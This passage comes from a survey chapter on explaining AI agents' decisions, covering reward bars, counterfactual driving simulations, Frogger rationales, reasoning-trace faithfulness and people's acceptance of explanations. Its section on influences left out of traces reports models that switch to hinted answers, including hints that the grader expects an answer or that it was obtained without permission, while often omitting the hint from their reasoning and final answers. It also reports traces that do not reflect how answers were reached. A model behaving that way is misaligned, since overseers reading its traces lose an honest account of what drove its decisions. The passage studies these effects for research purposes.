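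The ratings were less clear. On five-point scales, people rated the abstract causal explanations higher for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction than statements about a single variable. Compared with no explanation, the causal explanations scored significantly higher only for detail. People's ratings of their own understanding of the agent did not differ significantly, although those who saw the causal explanations were better at predicting it. Trust did not differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

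### Steps that make later steps possible

A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), first studied how people explain such an agent's play. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations, many of which mentioned a later action. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers".

The psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues call this pattern an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. Many puzzling steps in a plan work this way, including the reversed current in Fox and colleagues' electricity network. But people may think in such chains less often than the 240 explanations suggest, because participants wrote each one on the same page where they had just predicted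 the agent's next action.

The researchers also concede that the earlier equations model the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea and not why the agent chose it. They add a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, and train it to copy the agent's choices. A second network predicts which later action the present one enables, and the hand-drawn graph supplies the goal and filters out irrelevant variables. If a user asked why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks, the explanation would now be that it has fewer soldiers than the ideal 18 and that training more will enable it to attack.

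The decision tree can also answer "why not?" questions. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot rather than another barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks until the tree changes its choice, which happens at 1.99. In whole numbers, the agent would have built barracks if it had had fewer than two.

The tree is a substitute fitted to the agent's behavior. It predicted the StarCraft agent's actions 97% of the time, so it is a good guide to what the agent will do. But the researchers limited the tree to one end point per action to keep it readable, so with four actions it can make at most three tests. The agent's network may combine all nine variables in ways that no such tree can represent. A test for the number of barracks could also stand in for something that usually changes with it, such as how long the game has lasted.

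Ninety people tried the new explanations in three scenarios. Each person saw a different type of explanation in each scenario, then answered four questions about what to expect or do next. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an opponent | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

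The paper gives both figures for causal explanations in the fighting scenario. Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every task, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task.

In that task, people chose their own next action to help the agent, while in the other two they predicted what the agent would do. Someone who knows which later step the agent is preparing for may already know what to do next. The paper does not establish the reason for the large gain. Its results also can't separate the effect of mentioning a later action from the effect of using the decision tree, because the new explanations did both.

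*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead uses a causal model of the computation that derives a policy from a Markov decision process. If the rescue robot planned this way, an engineer could change the penalty for damage or the probability of getting stuck in the decision process, and see whether the detour was still the best choice. This would identify causes of the robot's decision, provided that the robot derives its policy by that computation. The approach is much harder to apply to a network that learned its policy from experience.

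### Splitting the expected reward

A single value for each action tells the commander little, because it combines safety, speed and everything else that earns the robot a reward.

*Reward decomposition* separates these parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents to predict each type of reward separately and choose the action with the highest total:

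Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types of reward c.

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the program subtracts one prediction from the other for each type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Amitai and colleagues' reward bars display the predictions behind these differences. For the rescue robot, the comparison of the detour with the corridor might look like this:

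| Type of reward | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|
| Avoiding damage | +8 |
| Saving time | +5 |
| Mapping new rooms | +1 |
| Battery charge | −6 |
| Wear on the tracks | −3 |

Five reasons are manageable, but some agents have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which begins with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages here add up to 9. Avoiding damage is worth 8, which isn't enough alone, but adding the time saved brings the total to 13, so the robot needn't mention the new rooms. The program can find this set by adding advantages from the largest down until they exceed the disadvantages.

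The explanation also has to show why each of these advantages is needed. Without the smaller one, the detour would have only 8 in its favour, so the program looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 8. Battery charge, at 6, is too small, but battery charge and wear together come to 9. The robot could then say, "The detour avoids damage and saves time, which together outweigh the extra battery charge and wear." If one action is better in every respect, both sets are empty, and the robot can say so.

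Unlike the arrows in the StarCraft graph, these numbers are part of the agent's own computation. The agent chooses its action by their total, so a large enough change in one would change the action. But the numbers do not show where the predictions come from. The bar for damage may be high because of the rubble or because the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble. The method also requires designers to divide the reward into types that the listener understands.

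### Predictions that decide the action but don't come true

An agent can base its choices on predictions that are wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this with an earlier training method, *hybrid reward architecture*, which trains the prediction for each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type from the next step on.

In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below some treasure and kept moving right, into a wall. Moving up would have ended the game with the treasure. Moving into the wall kept the game going, so the part for gold predicted that the agent would collect gold and the part for treasure predicted that it would take the treasure, but it did neither. A bar chart with a large value for gold would correctly explain why the agent preferred the wall, yet anyone who took it as a forecast would wrongly expect the agent to collect gold.

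SARSA, another common method, learns the value of the agent's behavior during training, which includes random actions taken to explore. The agent stops acting at random after training, but its predictions still factor in the harm from random mistakes.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use a version of Q-learning that updates every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest *total*. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy in problems small enough to store in a table. They give no such proof for the neural networks that larger problems need.

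Their method also helped find faults in a reward function. One of their agents learned to land a spacecraft. Close to the ground, its choices should have depended mostly on avoiding a crash, but the explanation showed that they depended almost entirely on extra rewards the designers had added to guide its learning, such as those for moving slowly and approaching the landing pad. The agent landed safely, so its behaviour alone gave no sign of this.

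### What people do with reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars with 124 people who had not studied AI. They watched an agent play a simple war game in which it attacked one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Each time, they predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

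Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005). This doesn't mean that people need both, because the bars made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was inconclusive (p = 0.086).

Part of the benefit of the bars may come from how the descriptions were marked. Descriptions earned marks for mentioning that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the bars show predicted scores. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars. But some people also learned things from the bars that the game didn't reveal. The agent's predictions included large penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking enemies. The researchers traced this "paranoia" to SARSA, since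 the agent had sometimes hit its allies at random during training. All eight people who noticed it had seen reward bars.

No explanation was consistently best at helping participants predict the agent's next move. At one decision point, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. Some who also had saliency maps predicted correctly, by combining the rewards with the attention the agent paid to its own health. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One participant with both explanations found it "confusing all around". That group also needed more extra time than the two explanations added in total when shown separately, and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

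*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two further experiments, in which 127 people judged agents that drove on a motorway and 159 judged agents that played Pac-Man. Participants had to identify each agent's priorities, for example whether speed ranked above or below changing lanes. Some saw situations that HIGHLIGHTS had selected, and others saw situations that were likely to occur. Half of the groups also saw reward bars.

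The bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. Selecting situations with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. Across all the agents, combining the two was no better than showing bars for likely situations. The combination may have helped with one motorway agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both explanations were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars for likely situations, but the margins of error overlap.

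These experiments suited reward bars particularly well. The paper acknowledges that asking whether an agent prefers speed to lane changes is close to asking which bar is taller. In Pac-Man, the researchers decided which answers were correct partly from the agents' predicted values, which the bars display. The agents had also learned through hybrid reward architecture, so their bars may have included rewards they would never collect. This matters less for questions about priorities than for questions about what the agent will do next.

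The bars made people more accurate without making them more satisfied or more confident. On the motorway, satisfaction and confidence ratings did not differ between groups. In Pac-Man, people rated every type of explanation somewhat higher than ordinary clips, but they rated the bars no higher than the HIGHLIGHTS clips, which had helped them less.

### Rerunning the road

What a car should do on the road depends on what other drivers do, and nobody can draw the causal graph in advance. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a graph with every relevant cause would be too large to understand, and that the system would often have to rebuild it as traffic changed. The paper's system, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can predict how a scene might continue.

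In one example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA answers that the car did so to reach its goal sooner. When the passenger asks why that was faster, CEMA answers that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating. The passenger first gets a purpose, the kind of answer people rated most highly in the driving study described earlier, and can then ask for the mechanism.

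CEMA finds these answers by rewinding the scene to a moment before the lane change and simulating many possible continuations. In some of them, the other vehicle slows down, and in others it doesn't. CEMA records whether the self-driving car changes lanes each time and what rewards it earns. Suppose 100 simulations give these results:

| Other vehicle | Car changes lanes | Car stays in its lane |
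|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 55 runs, 22 seconds to the goal | 10 runs, 30 seconds |
| Keeps its speed | 5 runs, 17 seconds | 30 runs, 18 seconds |

To find the mechanism, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from features of the scene. The car changes lanes in 85% of the runs where the other vehicle slows and in 14% of the other runs, so slowing ranks high as a cause. This follows Quillien and Lucas's theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing what tends to occur with the outcome.

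To find the purpose, CEMA compares the average rewards of the runs in which the car changes lanes with those of the runs in which it doesn't. This comparison can be misleading. In the table, changing lanes saves 8 seconds if the other vehicle slows and 1 second if it doesn't. But the car mostly changes lanes when the other vehicle slows, so the runs with a lane change average 21.6 seconds, compared with 21 for the rest. By CEMA's formula, changing lanes would appear to take longer. It would be safer to run the same scene twice, forcing the car to change lanes in one run and stay in its lane in the other, much as COViz forces an agent's second-best action.

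The problem may be rare in practice. Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA's causes matched experts' explanations in a range of driving scenes, even with many other vehicles present. Changing the number of simulations or the accuracy of the simulator made little difference. People rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as those written by other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars. These results do not show that people could predict the car's behavior any better.

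CEMA's causes do not fit into a single category. If the simulator uses the car's real planner, the simulated lane changes are the car's own choices. But the other drivers' behaviour comes from a traffic model, and a fitted statistical model identifies the factors associated with the car's choices. The result shows when the car would change lanes, but not how its planner reaches that decision.

CEMA runs its simulations in a fixed way, whereas in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a language model chooses what to simulate. In each round, the model sends a query to the simulator, receives the results as text and drafts an explanation. After the last round, it uses all the results to write a final answer to the user's question. It can follow up a surprising result, as a person might, by simulating the scene without a particular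 vehicle. It could also mention a cause that it never tested, so before relying on the answer, a reader should check that the simulations include a run without that cause and that the car acted differently in it.

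## When a language model gives the account

A language model can write "I turned back because of the rubble" whether or not rubble had anything to do with the turn. The commander knows every word of that sentence, so its medium is symbolic. But it may only resemble an explanation, because the model could have learned to write it from how people usually talk about robots and rubble.

Suppose the rescue robot runs on a language model. The commander could receive three kinds of text about the turn:

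- A *rationale* is text that a program writes to sound like what a person would say after the same action.
- A *reasoning trace* is the text the language model produces before it acts, such as "The corridor looks blocked, so I'll try the other wing."
- An *explanation on request* comes after the turn, when the commander asks for one.

Only the trace exists early enough to affect the turn. When the model answers the commander's question, it may use the trace, or it may answer without it, as an onlooker would.

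### Rationales that sound human

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which gave the researchers 225 moves with spoken reasons. The researchers used these to write a grammar that generates a suitable sentence for any move, and trained a neural network to reproduce the grammar's sentences. On new examples, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map.

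The network's input was the board before the move, the move, and the board afterwards. It received nothing from the agent's own computation, such as its action values, so its explanations could not be based on how the agent had chosen the move. Ehsan and colleagues accept this, writing that a rationalization need not reflect the true decision process and that people also make up plausible reasons on the spot.

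They then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome while robots fetched their food. The three robots behaved identically, but one gave rationales, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot with rationales first most often, and one wrote that it felt "like a friend rather than a robot".

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. They trained one version of the network with only a seven-by-seven window around the frog as input, and another with the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version generated an explanation about avoiding cars to the left and in front, while the second generated one about being more central and having more time to react.

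When 65 people compared the two styles, 48 said the whole-board rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the others. But the researchers had found that an agent could learn to play well from the small window alone, so a whole-board rationale could mention logs that such an agent never saw. In a separate study, 128 people rated rationales for frog moves that human players had made. The network wrote first-person reasons for these moves, although no artificial agent had chosen them.

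### The case against reading traces as explanations

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not read reasoning traces as explanations either, although traces look like better evidence because the model writes them before it answers. Kambhampati had earlier argued, with other co-authors, that machines need to explain themselves in symbols people share, and he doesn't think fluent text before an answer meets that need.

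A reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 writes a long text and then an answer. During training, a program checks the answer, and texts that end in correct answers are made more likely. Usually nothing checks the steps in between, so a text full of mistakes that happens to end in the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one.

The texts contain phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha", which a person might write when they notice something. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the model learned from much human writing, so it may just be imitating how people write when working through a problem. They also mention an early version of R1 that mixed English and Chinese in its traces. When DeepSeek retrained it on readable English traces, its answers became less accurate.

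They suggest that the text may work by improving the prompt. If T is a task and PA is some added text, PA helps whenever

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This inequality doesn't require PA to make sense to a person, though the same text could also be a sound argument. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that a reader can't rely on a trace being meaningful, and that anyone who needs to trust an answer should check the answer itself.

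### Search records from the wrong maze

Their main evidence comes from traces that a program can check line by line. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a record of how A\*, a standard search procedure, had solved the maze.

A\* scores each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h is the distance still to go if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The neighbouring cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2, so it scores 3. The cell (0, 3), on the far side from the goal, has g = 1 and h = 4, so it scores 5. A\* explores (1, 4) first. Its record has a "create" line each time it adds a cell to its list of options and a "close" line each time it finishes with one. A checking program can replay these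 lines and reject a record that goes through a wall, closes a cell that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

The researchers trained some models on correct records and others on shuffled records, which paired each maze with the search from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. They trained each model on 500,000 examples. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

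| Training mazes | Text before the path | Same kind of maze | Caves made by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops | Correct search | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops | Another maze's search | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Caves | Correct search | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Caves | Another maze's search | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models found correct paths far more often when they wrote something first, and text unrelated to the maze helped at least as much as text about it. Models trained on shuffled records never produced a valid search, even when their paths were correct. As the share of shuffled records grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the training text.

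The models trained on correct records also sometimes wrote invalid ones. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of correct paths through mazes without loops came with a valid search, compared with 81.1% of correct paths through caves. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the cave model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid search fell to 43.4%. The model for mazes without loops also improved, and its searches stayed valid.

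The length of a trace was also an unreliable sign of effort. The model wrote more on familiar mazes when A\* needed more steps, but this correlation disappeared on caves. The model solved five of 100 trivial problems with open space between start and goal, and often reached its 32,000-token limit without giving an answer.

These experiments show that a model can write a long, well-formed trace before a correct answer even when the trace is not how it reached that answer. They show less about models trained on relevant text. A model trained only on shuffled searches learns to write shuffled searches, which unsurprisingly don't explain its paths. On familiar mazes without loops, the model trained on correct searches nearly always wrote valid ones, even though a single bad line among thousands was enough to fail the check. The researchers could have changed one line of such a search to see whether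 the path changed too. They reported broadly similar results after training an existing language model with eight billion parameters on the same material.

A trace is *valid* if its steps are correct and *faithful* if it reflects what the model relied on. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the two because a faithful trace can still be wrong. If the rescue robot mistakes a fallen curtain for rubble, writes "rubble" and turns round for that reason, its trace is false but faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics to argue that if correct answers often come with invalid traces, researchers can't straightforwardly treat the traces as evidence of how a model reasons. That is a good reason to test traces, but checking whether their steps are correct can't establish whether they are faithful.

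### What readers make of the traces

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked four groups of 25 people to rate reasoning traces for questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. (Their introduction mentions a fifth group.) The first group saw R1's own traces, the second saw summaries of them, and the third saw explanations that another language model wrote afterwards. The fourth saw correct traces that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts in the passage.

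| What people rated, from 1 to 5 | R1's traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Algorithm's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 4.84 look like means. The algorithm's traces came first on every measure of interpretability, and R1's came last. The algorithm's traces were also the least mentally demanding, though people reported less effort with the summaries and later explanations. R1's traces are much longer than the others, so the ratings may partly reflect how tiring they were to read.

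The researchers also trained four smaller models on each kind of text. R1's traces, which people found hardest to follow, produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models. The algorithm's traces were among the least useful.

People's ratings can't show which text was faithful, because the study's questions on "faithfulness" were about whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the passage, not about what produced the answer. People gave the algorithm's traces an average of 4.86 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although no language model had written those traces. They were judging how well the text supported the answer, as Ehsan and colleagues' participants did with the frog.

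### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

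Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. When the model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the trace had acknowledged relying on the hint.

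Across 10,276 switches, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it had little to do with their size. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data on the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
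| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The exact rates are uncertain. A second method of judging the same traces gave 82.6% overall, and for one model it gave 98.9% where the first gave 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic test. Young attributes the difference to plainer hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some switches may also have been coincidences. Models switched to the target answer 186 times when Young only moved it to the top of the list. If a similar number of the 650 cases for the hint about an earlier conversation would have happened without the hint, then in more than a quarter of them the trace had no influence to acknowledge. Even so, the gaps are too large for coincidence alone to explain,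 so although traces often mention what influenced the answer, they also often omit it.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to explain it. Asking each model afterwards why it chose that answer would be a better test of explanations on request. The result still shows that someone who reads only the answer can miss an influence that is plain in the trace.

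Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who checked only for harmful hints would think its reasoning traces far more complete than they are.

### When the task needs the text

A model can accept a professor's answer without working anything out, so it can easily leave the professor out of its trace. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in the next step. But if a long task needs more steps than the model can manage at once, it has to write some of the work down.

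Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that manages a few files. It had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. The agent saw at the start which files were locked. Then, after its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switched the lock on one file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. A file that starts unlocked and is switched twice is unlocked again, so the agent has to count the switches. A simple program can replay the events and work out which files are locked.

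The two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, are small and can either reason first or give a command directly. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, the figure was about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The content of the text mattered. A row of dots as long as the usual reasoning did not bring the same benefit, and neither did reasoning from another episode or even an accurate table of the locks. When the agent was given reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, it acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

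This looks like the opposite of the maze result, where text about the wrong maze worked as well as text about the right one. But Valmeekam and colleagues had trained those models on irrelevant text, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi took existing models and changed the text only when the models were about to act. A model can learn to perform well with irrelevant text, but one that hasn't may depend heavily on what it writes. The file task is small and the models are far from the strongest available, so the result doesn't show how often larger agents depend on their text this way.

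In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Even with fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file in 21 of these cases. In all 21, its reasoning had concluded that the file was unlocked, so a supervisor reading the trace could have caught the mistake that led to the move.

An agent's step may also depend on text it wrote several steps earlier. When the agent kept its earlier notes but did no new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases. Without the notes, it did so in 10. To explain such a move, a supervisor would have to find the outdated note earlier in the record.

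### Comparing the trace with the action log

Agents that use tools leave a record that lets readers compare their stated reasoning with their actions. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) divides each step into a *thought*, the action the agent selects, and the input to that action, followed by an observation of the result. For the rescue robot, one step might consist of the thought "I should check the door before opening it", the action "use camera" and the input "door 4". If the action had been "open" instead, it would clearly not match the thought.

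Kambhampati and colleagues treat actions as separate from thoughts, even when both appear in the same stream of text. The tool that carries out an action has to be able to interpret it, and the agent may be unable to undo it. The log is therefore good evidence of what the robot did, but it can't confirm a motive. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the traces of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that the agents had coordinated, and that one trace included the idea of sacrificing the agent's own success for the group. A reader could confirm the coordination from a log of messages, but the idea of sacrifice appears only in the trace.

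Agreement between a model's stated thoughts and its actions is also weak evidence that the thoughts produced the actions. The Frogger rationales usually fitted the frog's moves because the network had learned to write text that fitted. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) considers the same problem in systems that turn camera images into movements. Such a system may use its written trace to produce the movement, so that each step affects what follows, or it may write the trace alongside a movement that depends only on the image. The log would look the same in both cases. To find out which is happening, researchers can change one step of the trace, such as "corridor blocked" to "corridor clear", and see whether the robot moves differently.

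### Removing the stated reason

Changing the trace shows whether the robot acts on its text, but the commander also wants to know whether the text depends on conditions in the building. If the robot gives rubble as its reason, somebody should also remove the rubble and check whether the reason changes. The file agent followed its reasoning even when the locks were different, so it would pass the first test but could still fail this one.

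A language model's account of a decision needs to be treated with some care, because the same account and the same action can have different causes. Suppose two robots both write "rubble" and turn away from a corridor full of dark rubble, but one avoids rubble and the other avoids anything dark.

| Corridor | Robot that avoids rubble | Robot that avoids dark patches |
|---|---|---|
| Dark rubble | Detour | Detour |
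| Clear, pale floor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Dark puddle, no rubble | Corridor | Detour |
| Pale rubble | Detour | Corridor |

Clearing the corridor completely doesn't distinguish the robots, because it removes the dark patch along with the rubble. The last two rows distinguish them, because each changes either the rubble or the patch and keeps the other. The second robot's account is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds, because it gives the wrong prediction in both rows.

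A robot may also have two reasons to avoid a corridor, each sufficient alone. If the corridor has both rubble and a sagging ceiling, clearing the rubble won't change the robot's route, even though the rubble alone would have been enough to keep it out. An account that mentioned only the rubble would be true but incomplete, and the commander would wrongly expect the robot to use the cleared corridor. Testing an account that mentioned both would mean removing both and checking whether the route changes.

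Mouseli and Moayedi's lock experiment was a test of this kind. The agent's note gave the state of a file, an event reversed that state, and the researchers checked whether the agent's decision to move the file changed accordingly. They scored the response from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall response and 1 means every decision changed in the right direction. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it had only its old notes, and 0.33 when it also reasoned afresh. Its current reasoning was therefore a better guide to its decisions than its old notes were, though still far from a complete one.

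The same test works for a trace, a rationale or an explanation on request, because it compares the account with the agent's behaviour and doesn't depend on who wrote the account or when. The account is faithful if it correctly predicts what the agent does when the stated reason is removed and everything else stays the same. The commander could describe the four corridors to the robot in advance, ask which way it would go in each, and then run the robot through them in a simulator to check its answers.

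## Why people accept an explanation, and when they should not

Usually the commander will read the robot's account, judge whether it is good enough, and either let the robot carry on or call it back, rather than run it through four simulated corridors before every turn. She *accepts* the explanation if she stops questioning the route. She *understands* the robot if she can predict what it will do. She *relies on it rightly* if she lets it carry on when its plan is good and calls it back when the plan is bad. Several things, including the mere presence of a reason, make people accept an explanation without helping them understand the agent or rely on it rightly.

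### Reasons with nothing in them

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this at a library copying machine in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to start copying and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard either "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, or "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

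| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues call such a reason *placebic*. They think people were following a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, without attending to what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference. The real one seemed to help, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

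According to a popular retelling, quoted in the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), both reasons made people more than 50% more likely to agree. The empty reason had that effect only for small favours, and even then the evidence is thin. The difference between giving no reason and giving the empty one was five people, and one of the two experimenters knew what the researchers expected. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) repeated the experiment with variations. Two of its studies, with 42 and 96 people, could have reproduced the original result, but neither did. In another, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". If any reason were enough, both would have worked equally well.

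Letting a stranger copy five pages also doesn't require believing anything. But robots are likely to give similarly empty reasons. "I have to make copies" cites a purpose, which raters in the driving study valued highly, and it is empty only because the listener already knew the purpose. If the commander asks why the robot avoided the corridor, "I am going to the casualty" is just as empty, since she sent it there.

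*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews studies of empty explanations from machines, which have mixed results. In one, empty explanations did as much as real ones to change people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In a third, they increased trust only when people thought a human was giving them. In a fourth, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. People may therefore examine a machine's reasons more closely than a person's in some settings.

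Real explanations can also raise trust without making a system seem easier to understand. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Its 213 participants saw an explanation as a picture, as rules or in ordinary language. All three formats raised overall trust, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.26). Participants also rated the system as more reliable, but their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was did not consistently rise. The experiment had no empty explanation for comparison, so it can't show whether trust rose because of the explanations' content or simply because participants were given an explanation.

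### The feeling of understanding

People judge their own understanding poorly, even when no machine is involved. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure from Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who taught people a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they knew how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. Participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

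People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain something. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions or for a mechanism. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel she knows how the connection works. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar mistake, in which people who understand what they can observe assume they also understand what underlies it. Ordinary clips may have satisfied people in the COViz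 study for the same reason.

A plan resembles a recipe, so the commander can probably tell whether she knows its steps. The robot's policy is more like a mechanism. After watching several detours, she may feel that she knows how the robot chooses routes when she knows only which routes it chose. As Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests, she could test her understanding before relying on the robot by writing down what it will do at a smoke-filled stairwell and why. If she gets stuck, she has found a gap in her understanding that a satisfaction rating wouldn't have revealed.

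Having an explanation on hand could make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as something they know. They may also take a shallow answer for a deep one if they think the source is an authority.

### Simple, detailed and long explanations

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms or two diseases had caused one each. People tended to prefer the single disease unless the two diseases together were much more probable.

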